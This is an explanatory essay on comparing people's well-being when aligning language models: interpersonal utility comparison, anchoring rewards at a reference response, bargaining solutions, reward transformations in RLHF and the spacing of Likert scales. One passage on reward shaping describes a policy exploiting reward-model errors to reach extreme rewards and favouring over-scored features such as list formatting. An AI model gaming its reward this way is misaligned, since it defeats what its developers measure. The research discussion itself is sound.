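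Harsanyi (2008) replied in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that everyone makes such comparisons, such as when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. People make mistakes in these comparisons, especially about those from very different backgrounds, but a judgement that can be mistaken is not meaningless. Greaves and Lederman add an example that is hard to deny: giving up five dollars harms a comfortable donor far less than a mosquito net is expected to benefit a child in a malarial region.

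These replies are convincing for large differences, but small ones may decide the outcome under a maximin rule. Harsanyi himself thought comparisons work well for ordinary pleasures and calamities but may fail for esoteric tastes, such as a devotion to abstract art that the observer does not share. By the same reasoning, a builder can be fairly confident that a wrong drug dose is worse for Ana than a dull poem is for Ben, but much less confident about which of two people dislikes an answer's tone more. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models this situation with a ranking that orders some pairs of people and leaves others unranked.

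If Robbins is right, an anchor is a decision that somebody has to defend, whereas if Harsanyi is right, it is an estimate that could be wrong. Either way, the builder has to write down what the anchor implies about how people's scores compare.

### Judging that x for me is better than y for you

One way to find out who is worse off is to ask people whether they would rather be Ana with response A or Ben with response C. Economists call this an extended preference, because it covers who one is as well as what one gets.

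*La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow, 2014), the Spanish translation of a 1978 essay, defends such judgements. A sick person can prefer to be well even if no cure exists, so a preference does not have to correspond to a choice that anyone can make. Arrow then proposes listing everything that affects a person's satisfaction, including personal traits, so that the list would contain, for example, both wine and the ability to appreciate it. He argues that everyone must have the same utility function over the complete list, because it leaves out no difference between people.

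Harsanyi wrote the same idea as U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i). Here A_i is person i's situation, R_i lists the psychological traits produced by genes, upbringing and experience, and V is one function for everybody. A reward model that takes a description of the rater as an input has this form. Training it on each rater's own comparisons still does not determine V, because V(A, R) + c(R) predicts the same choices for any function c, so the unknown constant for each person is now an unknown function of their traits.

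Direct comparisons between people could supply c(R) if people agreed on them, but Arrow doubted that they would. If your satisfaction depends on a quality that I lack, I can only guess how satisfied you are, and my guess may differ from your own judgement. Arrow's construction requires everyone who makes the comparison to reach the same answer. He also worried that reducing people to a list of qualities denies their individuality.

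Harsanyi argued that apparent disagreements come from incomplete descriptions. On his view, two people who rank a life of adventure and a quiet life differently will agree once each description includes the causes that would give someone a taste for that life. Broome (1998) rejects this argument in *Extended preferences*, and Greaves and Lederman retell his counterexample. Olga values understanding above money, and Neil does the reverse. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking, whatever caused those loves, and Neil would rather be the banker. The causes of their own tastes also shaped how they judge these fuller descriptions, so adding causes to the descriptions does not remove the disagreement. Such differences in taste are common, so a builder cannot assume that people's extended preferences agree.

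Disagreement can even make consistent comparison impossible. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer a long answer to a short one for themselves. Both judge that Ana with the short answer is better off than Ben with the long one, and that Ben with the short answer is better off than Ana with the long one. A ranking that respects each person's own preference and everything they agree on is circular, because it places Ana-long above Ana-short, Ana-short above Ben-long, Ben-long above Ben-short, and Ben-short above Ana-long.

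Greaves and Lederman argue that the obvious fix, requiring everyone who judges Ben's situation to accept Ben's own preferences about it, does not rescue the project. Its defenders must override some people's preferences about their own lives, leave many comparisons open, or accept an implausible account of how preferences make lives better. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, instead allows the judges to disagree. A builder could follow him and ask a panel to compare Ana's situation with Ben's, but would also need a rule for combining the panel's answers.

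### Finding an equivalent on a common ladder

The equivalence approach avoids cross-person judgements by using only each person's judgement of their own situation. *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* (Fleurbaey, 2008) explains it with income and health. Someone with an income of 200 and fair health who would give up 50 to be in good health has an equivalent income of 150. Good health is the reference for everyone, and people with lower equivalent incomes count as worse off.

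Instead of using money, a builder could write a ladder of reference answers, each of which everyone considers better than the last. The builder would then find the rung that each person considers exactly as good as the answer they got. Ordinary comparisons are enough to find it, because at that rung the person picks each answer half the time, however noisy their choices are. The rungs give levels but no unit, so averaging rung numbers over many prompts would need a further assumption.

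For example, suppose answers have scores for accuracy and warmth. Ana gives accuracy twice the weight of warmth, and Ben does the reverse. Ana gets an answer with accuracy 7 and warmth 1, and Ben gets one with accuracy 8 and warmth 2. Here are their equivalent rungs on three ladders, where k is the number of the rung:

| Ladder | Ana's rung | Ben's rung | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy k, warmth 1 | 7 | 10 | Ana |
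| Accuracy k, warmth k | 5 | 4 | Ben |
| Accuracy k, warmth 5 | 5 | 2 | Ben |

On the second ladder, Ben is worse off even though his answer is both more accurate and warmer. Fleurbaey shows that this result, which critics find unacceptable, is hard to avoid. Most people would agree that Ana with (5, 5) is better off than Ben with (4, 4). Ana finds (7, 1) as good as (5, 5), and Ben finds (8, 2) as good as (4, 4). Anyone who accepts that judgment and respects these indifferences must place Ana with (7, 1) above Ben with (8, 2). Fleurbaey gives up the general principle that a person with more of everything is better off than someone with less, and keeps it only along the ladder.

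The more serious objection is that who counts as worst off depends on the choice of ladder. Fleurbaey responds by choosing the reference on ethical grounds. At a good reference, it seems reasonable to compare people without asking about their preferences, as many would compare the incomes of two healthy people. He also points out that a higher reference level gives more priority to people who lack something and care about it a lot. The table shows this for Ben and warmth.

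Because the approach does not measure feelings, it gives two people with the same preferences in the same situation the same level, even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey replies that moods can be part of the situation. He also objects to using reported satisfaction, because the person whom both agree has the better life may report less satisfaction if their life used to be better still. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015) make the same case against satisfaction levels in *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*. Absolute ratings may likewise record disappointed expectations as low quality.

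### A common unit without common levels

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when it is consistent to treat people's utilities as measured in one unit. They do not claim that the numbers match anyone's feelings. Their starting point is a case in which each person s has a quasilinear utility function over two goods:

u_s(x₁, x₂) = v_s(x₂) + x₁

People may value the second good differently, but getting t more units of the first good raises any person's utility by exactly t, so the first good provides a common unit for comparing their utilities.

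Caradonna and Raines generalise the stick to any family of transformations φ_t of the social state. Applying φ_0 changes nothing, and applying φ_t and then φ_t′ is the same as applying φ_(t+t′). The family is a common unit if, for every person s, every state x and every feasible t,

u_s(φ_t(x)) = u_s(x) + t

For smooth utilities that meet a mild regularity condition, a common unit provably exists exactly when every state allows some small change that raises everyone's utility at the same rate. No such change exists if people's interests are directly opposed. A common unit can also fail to exist for two people with identical preferences if one person's utility is a curved transformation of the other's.

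A policy gives each response a probability, so changes in policy can serve as transformations. Ana's original scores for responses A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and Ben's are 0, 1, 2 and −1. If the policy can use all four responses, moving a probability of t/2 from D to B raises both average rewards by t, so this shift is a common unit. If the policy can use only A, B and C, every gain for Ana is an equal loss for Ben, and no common unit exists.

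When a unit exists, it is usually not the only one. The builder could instead declare that moving probability from D to A benefits both people equally. In the original scores this move gives Ana 3 points for every point it gives Ben, so Ben's scores must be tripled to match. Each choice of unit leads to a different sum:

| Shift treated as an equal gain | Ben's multiplier | Totals for A, B, C | Highest sum |
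|---|---|---|---|
| D to B | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | three-way tie |
| D to A | 3 | 2, 4, 6 | C |
| D to C | 1/3 | 2, 1.3, 0.7 | A |

When all four responses are available, the policy can change Ana's and Ben's average rewards independently, so for any positive multiplier for Ben, some shift of probability would justify it. With only A, B and C, the policy can't change the two averages independently, and no positive multiplier produces a common unit. The choice of multipliers also narrows when there are more people than independent ways to change the policy, because some people's rewards then depend on others'. Caradonna and Raines show that a proportional transformation, which multiplies the chance of avoiding the worst outcome, turns the sum into Nash welfare. They accept that choosing among units requires further economic or ethical argument.

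Even a well-chosen unit does not make people's utility levels comparable, because, as Caradonna and Raines prove, it fixes each person's utility only up to an additive constant. If Ben's utility satisfies the equation above, so does Ben's utility plus 3, and adding 3 is what changed maximin's choice from B to A. Their theorem on aggregation supports the sum instead. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers obtained a result that left only the sum when people share a unit but not levels. The theorem shows that this result still holds for a rule that has to handle only utilities in a common unit. This gives unit comparability a firmer basis, but the builder still needs a separate claim about levels to justify maximin.

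### Equality at the anchors as a fair stipulation

A builder can supply the missing claim by stipulating that the system treats everyone as equally well off at the anchor. The claim is then a rule of fair treatment, like giving each voter one vote without checking who cares most about the election. Fleurbaey takes a related view, calling comparison between people an ethical exercise that has to involve fairness.

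Stipulating that the anchor has the same score for everyone lets a builder compare scores without measuring anyone's mental state, and people who disagree about well-being may still accept the rule. But the stipulation can be unfair. If the anchor is a refusal by the assistant, Ana and Ben both get zero when it refuses, even though Ana can ring a colleague and Ben has nobody else to ask. A defender can answer that the assistant is responsible only for what it adds to people's lives. That answer is reasonable if the scale measures complaints about the assistant but not if it measures well-being, so a builder who relies on the stipulation should not report the scores as levels of well-being.

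### A test for any proposed anchor

Before collecting data, the builder should write down the claim of equality that the anchor implies and ask who could reasonably reject it. This question borrows from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who judged moral principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them.

A claim that two people's scores are comparable should name the people, the point on the scale and what the scale measures. "A refusal scores zero for everyone" is too vague, but Ben could dispute "a refusal leaves Ana and Ben with equally strong complaints". A claim about units should be just as specific. An example is "moving from a refusal to response B is an equal gain for Ana and Ben", which either of them could dispute if they get much less out of B.

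An objection is reasonable if it concerns something the scale is meant to measure and the person making it would accept the same objection from others. Ben can reasonably object because he lacks other help, but not because he wants his favourite response to win. Every anchor will disappoint somebody, so the builder has to compare alternative anchors. If Ben's objection is reasonable and a different anchor would raise only weaker objections, the builder should switch to that anchor. If Ana and Ben have equally good reasons to claim the lower starting point, treating them as equal is easier to defend than favouring either.

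## Setting the zero at a reference response

A builder who has only pairwise comparisons can give everyone's scores a common zero by comparing every candidate response with the same reference response. The builder would then have to defend the claim that people who get the reference response are equally well off, or that the system may fairly treat them as if they were.

### From win rates to anchored rewards

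The builder chooses a reference response y_ref for each prompt and has each person compare the candidates with it. Repeated comparisons, or a reward model fitted to that person's choices, give the probability p_i(y) that person i prefers response y to the reference. The anchored reward is the log-odds of winning:

s_i(y) = log(p_i(y) / (1 − p_i(y)))

| Win rate against the reference | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
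|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored reward | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 |

The log-odds undo the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry formula, so s_i(y) equals r_i(y) − r_i(y_ref). Any constant added to all of a person's rewards for the prompt cancels, and the reference scores 0 for everyone.

Extreme win rates are hard to measure. A response with a true win rate of 99.9% will probably win all of 100 comparisons, but a response with a true rate of 99% will also do so more than a third of the time, although their anchored rewards are 6.9 and 4.6. The builder can avoid this problem by using an intermediate response. If y beats a middling response 88% of the time, and the middling response beats the reference 88% of the time, each reward difference is 2, so y's anchored reward is 4, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

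Each person's rewards are still measured in units of their own choice noise, but the size of the unit cannot turn a gain into a loss. Comparisons with a reference therefore show who gains and who loses from a response, but not who gains most.

### The reference as a disagreement point

Economists use the same device to study bargaining. In a bargaining problem, several parties can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements, and each gets a fallback payoff if they fail to agree. These fallback payoffs make up the disagreement point. If we treat the reference response's rewards as the disagreement point, the anchored rewards are the parties' gains from agreement.

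*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) gives a small example. Two people get nothing unless they choose the same composer. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. Choosing Bach gives the highest total, choosing Stravinsky gives the highest minimum, and tossing a fair coin between the two gives the highest product of average payoffs, which are 3 and 1.5.

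John Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of gains, which is the same rule as Nash welfare of gains. The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai derived from axioms in 1977, maximises the smallest gain and is the same rule as gain-based maximin. Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution in 1975 that equalises gains as fractions of the most each party could get. In the example these maximums are 4 and 2, so the coin toss gives each person 75% of their maximum.

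*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the choice among these solutions as a choice of axiom. The most important axiom here is that the solution should not depend on the unit of each person's rewards. When differences in choice noise multiply one person's rewards, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay the same, but Kalai's can change. The advantage of Kalai's solution is that, under the usual assumptions of bargaining theory, new options never make anyone worse off.

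*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies bargaining theory to groups that must share one prediction model. The disagreement point is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average income for everybody, and a group gains when its prediction error falls. In data from North Dakota, using age to predict income could reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Equal reductions would therefore give white workers nearly all of their possible gain and non-white workers only a small part of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each group 57% of its possible gain. In 26% of the 400 combinations of state, predictor and division into groups in the data, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other.

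A builder could adapt this to responses by dividing each person's anchored reward by the anchored reward of that person's favourite available response. This cancels the noise, but the result is unreliable for anyone whose favourite scores barely above the reference. The error bound that Han and colleagues prove has the same problem, since it grows as the smallest possible gain among the groups shrinks.

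They also prove that their rule leaves no group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is itself an option. The proof also covers gain-based maximin, because the baseline gives everyone a gain of 0, so the option with the highest minimum gain cannot have a minimum below 0.

### An efficient reference always wins

The drawback of protecting against losses is that gain-based maximin can do no better than return the reference when the reference is available and efficient. An option is efficient if no other available option is better for someone without being worse for someone else.

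To see why, suppose the smallest gain from some response y is at least 0, which is the reference's smallest gain. Then nobody is worse off with y than with the reference. Since the reference is efficient, nobody can be better off with y either. Everyone's gain is therefore exactly 0, so everyone finds y as good as the reference.

Ana scores responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and Ben scores them at 0, 1 and 2. All three are efficient, and each wins when it is the reference:

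| Reference | Smallest gain from A | Smallest gain from B | Smallest gain from C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 | A |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 | B |
| C | −2 | −1 | 0 | C |

A builder who chooses an efficient reference has therefore already chosen the outcome. Correcting the units would not change this, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a loss into a gain. Nash's solution would not help either, because it requires an option that gives everyone a positive gain, and there is none. Han and colleagues advise against using a baseline that is already a compromise between the groups, such as a model fitted to their pooled data, because a group satisfied with the compromise would have no reason to bargain.

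Efficient references are easy to find in large populations. If the reference is the unique favourite of even one person, any change hurts that person. Even if each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of gaining from a change, the chance that all of them gain is about 0.6%. Averaging gains within a few groups makes improvements easier to find, but it can hide losses within a group.

Averaging over prompts also helps. Suppose a new answer to one prompt gives Ana a gain of 3 and Ben a loss of 1, and a new answer to another prompt does the reverse. Each change hurts somebody, so a builder who applies the rule prompt by prompt keeps the reference both times. The two changes give each person an average gain of 1, so a builder who averages first accepts both. The averages make sense only if each person's choice noise is about the same on both prompts.

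### Dividing the gains over a poor reference

With the curt refusal D as the reference, everyone has something to gain from A, B and C. The rule picks B, which gives Ana and Ben a gain of 2 each.

A poor reference makes it possible for everyone to gain, but the plans that achieve this still have to be found. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played the representatives of three groups, each of which received a fallback payoff if any representative voted no. Two of the four possible plans benefited everyone, yet the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games. This rose to 31 of 60 when the proposer could see how many groups gained under each plan. The voters accepted all 37 of these offers, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. In an earlier study with another model, majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers,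 all at one group's expense, while unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. These stylised games used models in place of people, but they suggest that a veto can protect a minority and is not enough by itself to find agreements that help everyone, whereas gain-based maximin searches for them directly.

A poor reference can also be worse for some people than for others. Suppose it is a technical summary that Ana scores at 1 and Ben at −1. Response A now gives each of them a gain of 1, while the smallest gains from B and C are 0 and −1. The rule picks A, which leaves Ana at 2 and Ben at 0, so Ben is still two points behind, as he was at the reference. If the policy can mix A, B and C, Ana's and Ben's average rewards always total 2. For a reference with scores a and b, the rule gives each person a gain of (2 − a − b)/2 whenever a mixture can achieve this, so the gap between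 them stays at a − b.

Keeping the gap is reasonable if the builder is responsible only for what the system adds and the gap has other causes. It is much harder to defend if the reference is an earlier version of the same system, because the builder then caused the gap. For example, a speaker of a language that the untuned model writes badly might prefer a fluent answer to the reference 95% of the time, which gives an anchored reward of about 3. The rule then counts this person among the best served, even if the new answer is still worse than what English speakers had before tuning. The builder could subtract the initial gap from this person's gains, but comparisons with the reference cannot show how large that gap is.

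Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) describe a similar choice in *BA-DPO*. Their method corrects preference training for annotators who favour an irrelevant attribute, such as a signature whose first name suggests a particular ethnicity. The votes show how biased annotators are relative to one another but do not fix a shared constant, which controls how often the trained model produces the attribute. A developer can set this constant to keep the reference model's rate, including any existing imbalance, or to aim for a stated target such as an even split. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that the labels do not determine.

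### Comparing candidate references

The next table lists plausible scores for each candidate reference in the Ana and Ben example. We assume that the untuned model produces A, B, C and D equally often and that the human writer shares Ana's tastes.

| Reference | Ana's score | Ben's score | Smallest gains from A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | B |
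| Refusal | −1 | −1 | 1, 2, 1 | B |
| Human-written answer | 2 | 0 | 0, −1, −2 | A |
| Minimally acceptable answer | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | B |
| Best alternative without the system | 1 | −1 | 1, 0, −1 | A |

The untuned model's output is easy to obtain for every prompt. The tuned policy can always fall back on it, so the guarantee against losses applies. Because the output is random, the developer has to average over several samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) already measures a policy's quality by its win rate against the base model, and notes that any other source of responses could be used for the comparison instead. The untuned model usually leaves room for improvement, as it did in the experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, where tuning helped groups with opposed tastes. But if the developer uses each release as the reference for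 the next, that room shrinks, and the rule eventually preserves whatever compromise the last release reached.

A refusal can be worded the same way for everyone, and on ordinary questions it leaves large gains to divide. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal is a worse reference for helpfulness, because almost every useful answer beats it and the win rates are too extreme to measure well. On a dangerous request, a refusal may be somebody's favourite response, in which case no other response is better for everyone. People also differ in how much worse off a refusal leaves them.

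A human-written answer is a standard that people can inspect, but it takes time to write and reflects the writer's tastes. A very good one is likely to be efficient, but it may also be better than anything the model can produce. In that case, the guarantee against losses no longer applies, and the rule only minimizes the largest loss.

Setting the zero at a minimally acceptable answer leaves room for gains and gives it a clear meaning, since any answer with a negative score is worse than acceptable. But it is hard to agree on what is acceptable. If each person applies their own standard, the zero is no longer a shared response and works more like a point labelled "acceptable" on a rating scale.

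A person's best alternative without the system is closest to the disagreement point in a real negotiation. The builder can measure gains over it by asking people whether they would rather have the system's answer or do what they would have done without it. But setting the zero there favours people with good alternatives. Ana has a good alternative and Ben does not, so the rule picks A, Ana's favourite, to make her gain as large as his. People would also have a reason to exaggerate how good their alternatives are, which they would not have if the builder fixed the reference response.

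For most systems, the best reference seems to be a plain, competent answer that leaves obvious room for improvement. The untuned model's response is a reasonable substitute if the builder keeps the same version of that model as the reference for later releases and separately checks which people it serves badly.

### References that vary by prompt

A reward model can add a different constant for each prompt, so the builder has to subtract the reference response's reward on the same prompt. When Wang and colleagues instead used 0 as the reference reward for every prompt, their transformed rewards performed worse than untransformed ones.

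A reference is rarely equally good on all prompts. If the builder averages each person's gains, only the reference's average reward for that person affects the comparison. This can still be unfair when people ask different things. Suppose Ana asks about law, where the reference is strong, and Ben asks for recipes, where it is weak. Ana's gains will look small, so the rule will give priority to her. If the builder instead takes the minimum gain across people separately for each prompt, the rule keeps the reference wherever it is efficient and shares out gains only on the other prompts.

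For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of rewards, estimated from 64 responses per prompt sampled from the model they were about to tune. They had one reward model for helpfulness, so each prompt had one standard. With a separate reward model for each person, Ana's 85th percentile and Ben's would usually belong to different responses. A builder who wants a shared reference should fix the response rather than the percentile, and let each person score it.

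### Centring and transforming rewards in practice

Developers have centred rewards on a reference for years, mostly for technical reasons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base model's outputs, which kept its scale consistent across training runs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) included human-written reference summaries in its comparisons and trained the reward model to predict the log-odds that a summary was the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifted the reward model so that human demonstrations scored 0 on average, because such shifts don't change the training loss.

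Centring alone makes no difference with a single reward model, as Wang and colleagues confirmed in an experiment. With one reward model per person, subtracting each model's average reward for the demonstrations would give everyone a common zero if the builder compares averages over the same prompts. This shift would not remove constants that differ between prompts.

Other methods transform the centred reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) applies the sigmoid, which turns the reward back into the chance of beating the reference, and averages this chance over several reference responses. The score cannot exceed 1, so the policy gains little by exploiting errors in the reward model to reach extreme rewards. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the same chance:

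u(y) = log sigmoid(r(y) − r(y_ref))

The transformed reward u rises almost one for one with the raw reward r well below the reference, and flattens towards 0 above it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Tuning on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the better response by about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference between the two if the reference is already good. Tuning on the transformed reward multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

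The transformation matters when the builder averages over prompts, as these two policies show for one person:

| Win rate against the reference | Average log-odds | Average win rate | Average log win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every prompt | 1.10 | 75% | −0.29 |
| 50% on half the prompts, 99% on the rest | 2.30 | 74.5% | −0.35 |

Average log-odds favour the uneven policy because they keep rising as already good answers improve. The other two measures favour the even policy. A builder who wants to avoid bad answers has reason to prefer the transformed reward, though it ignores most differences above the reference.

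Wang and colleagues tuned a small language model for helpfulness and harmlessness, separately and together. When they tuned for one goal at a time, transformed rewards gave better results than raw rewards at every distance from the starting model, as measured by two separate evaluator models. The models tuned with transformed rewards also relied less on features that reward models score too highly, such as list formatting.

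To combine the goals, they add the transformed rewards. If the judgements are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference on both goals. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each goal, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed log-odds are equal, but the sum of transformed rewards favours the first, which is about 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both. The choice of reference also implicitly weights the goals, because a goal with a lower reference counts as satisfied sooner.

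Wang and colleagues combined scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but a builder could combine scores for Ana and Ben instead. The rule would then maximise the product of their win rates, which is 0.25 at the reference. A change that lowers Ana's score by 1 point and raises Ben's by 3 gives win rates of 27% and 95%, with a product of 0.256, so the rule accepts it even if the reference is efficient. Gain-based maximin would reject it. Ana still has some protection, because Ben's win rate cannot exceed 100%, so the rule would never accept a change from the reference that pushes hers below 25%. This protection weakens quickly as the population grows. With ten people, the rule could accept a change that reduces Ana's win rate to about 0.1% if the other nine gain enough.

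## Collecting absolute ratings and Likert scores

A win rate against a reference response shows whether a person gained, but not whether they ended up with a good answer. A builder can find that out by collecting absolute ratings, where each rater judges one response at a time. This works if raters mean roughly the same thing by their answers.

### What each instrument can fix

A Likert scale gives the rater a few ordered, labeled options, such as 1 (very bad), 2 (bad), 3 (acceptable), 4 (good) and 5 (very good). A slider lets the rater pick any number from 0 to 100, usually with labels only at the two ends. A threshold question, such as "Is this answer acceptable?", takes a yes or no.

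| Instrument | Order of responses | Spacing between them | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | yes, with many ties | only if the steps are equal in value | a label with a clear meaning |
| 0–100 slider | yes, with few ties | only if equal distances are equal in value | only if the builder labels a point |
| One threshold question | only between a "yes" and a "no" | only from how often a rater says yes | the threshold |
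| Two threshold questions | three levels | the distance between the thresholds serves as the unit | either threshold |

A threshold question works much like a comparison with a reference response. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison between the rated item and an imaginary item at a neutral level, which their model learns from the data. With yes-or-no answers and a separate threshold t_i for each person, the idea becomes

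P(person i says yes to y) = sigmoid(r_i(y) − t_i)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold in place of the second response. The person's unknown constant cancels, as it does with a reference response, so the builder can set the zero of every person's scale at "acceptable", although raters may differ in what they accept.

Sliders seem to give the most detail, but not every rater uses that detail. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some survey respondents use only the bottom, middle and top of a numeric scale, and suggested that people who are less comfortable with numbers simplify the scale this way. On a slider, such a rater may give 0 to an answer that others would put at 20. A maximin rule would then treat this person as the worst off because of how they use the slider.

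### Unequal steps and the rules they harm

The numbers on a Likert scale put the labels in order, but moving from "very bad" to "bad" may not be worth the same as moving from "good" to "very good". Even if all raters agree on what the labels mean, the five labels could have values of 1, 2.25, 3.5, 4.25 and 5, with the lower steps worth more than the upper ones.

If Ana rates response A 5, Ben rates it 1, and both rate response B 3, maximin picks B. B's lowest value is 3 with equal steps and 3.5 with the uneven ones, while A's is 1 with both. The earlier table of invariances implies that maximin makes the same choice under any shared values that keep the labels in order. The sum depends on the spacing, since A and B tie at 6 with equal steps but B wins 7 to 6 with the uneven ones. Gain-based maximin, Nash welfare and prioritarian welfare also depend on the spacing.

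Maximin's protection does not extend to averages over many prompts. Suppose Ana gives every answer from a policy a 3, while Ben gives 40% of the answers a 1 and the rest a 5.

| Values of the labels | Ana's average | Ben's average | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Ana |
| 1, 2.25, 3.5, 4.25, 5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | Ben |

The ratings and the meanings of the labels are the same in both rows, yet a different person is worse off.

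A builder can avoid the problem by not averaging. Medians keep their order under any relabelling, as Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) point out in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. But Ben's median rating is 5, which hides his bad answers. Lower percentiles are just as robust and more useful here, since the 20th percentile is 3 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The share of answers below "acceptable", which is 0% for Ana and 40% for Ben, doesn't depend on the spacing either.

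### The dispute over average happiness

Economists have long debated the same problem in happiness surveys, which typically ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. If they are right, the finding that marriage increases happiness is among the results in doubt, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*.

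An average rating equals the lowest label plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step times the share of ratings above it. All of Ana's ratings are above the first two steps and none are above the last two, while 60% of Ben's are above each step. Ana is ahead on the lower steps and Ben on the upper ones, so relabelling can reverse their order by changing which steps are larger. If one of them were ahead on every step, no relabelling could reverse the order. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* provides a simple test of whether relabelling can reverse a regression result. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for a robust ranking.

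Researchers often try to get round this by assuming that happiness is normally distributed in each group and estimating each group's mean and spread (standard deviation) from the answers. Bond and Lang reply that the ranking still depends on the scale unless the spreads are exactly equal. Suppose one group has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a spread of 2. The first group is happier on average on this scale. But the survey records only which thresholds people pass, so a scale that replaces every level x, and every threshold, with e^x fits the answers equally well. If a group has mean μ and spread σ on the original scale, its average on the new one is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is 2.7 for the first group and 7.4 for the second. The ranking reverses because the second group has more people at the very top, where the new scale stretches the differences.

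Bond and Lang's critics accept the mathematics but ask whether people use scales so unevenly in practice. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction predicts what people do next. People who were less satisfied with their home, partner or job were more likely to leave within a year, and people less satisfied with their health were more likely to go to hospital. In nine of twelve tests, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a combined set of economic and social variables. The chance of leaving fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction, although the relationship was somewhat curved.

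This is good evidence that the numbers are meaningful, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal, because people's chance of leaving may not rise evenly with their dissatisfaction. If both this relationship and people's use of the scale are curved, the curves could cancel and leave a straight line between ratings and the chance of leaving.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measured the spacing more directly. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the eleven numbers on a line so that the gaps showed how they had understood the scale. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. This measure is 0 for equal gaps and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. It averaged about 0.17, and about 36% of the respondents who passed the checks said they wanted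 equal gaps. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave similar or smaller values.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but only about 25% if the unevenness had to stay within the average range of 0.15 to 0.20. Almost none of the statistically significant main results could change sign within that range. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. For instance, the income needed to make up for unemployment varied substantially even under plausible spacings.

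These results are reassuring for research on large groups, but less so for an egalitarian rule. The uneven scale in the Ana and Ben example scores only 0.14, less than the average respondent's unevenness, yet it still changes who is worse off. People also space the steps differently, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that education, income and other characteristics explained little of the variation. Such differences may partly cancel in a large group, but they matter more under maximin, which can base its choice on a single person.

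### Where people put the neutral point

Survey researchers have also looked for a natural zero on the life-satisfaction scale, called the neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. As Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* explains, researchers can compare the quality of people's lives without it if answers are comparable between people and the steps on the scale are equal. They do need it to weigh improving lives against extending them.

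Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 2.82, but the estimates ranged from 0.56 to 6.05, largely because the surveys asked different questions:

| What the survey asked for | Estimate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 |
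| A choice between policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 |
| The level at which people would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101 |

The estimates of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same pilot survey in Britain, so nationality does not explain the difference between them. Dupret and Plant show how much the choice of neutral point matters. If saving someone's life gives them 30 more years at a satisfaction of 7, the benefit is 60 points with a neutral point of 5 and 150 points with a neutral point of 2.

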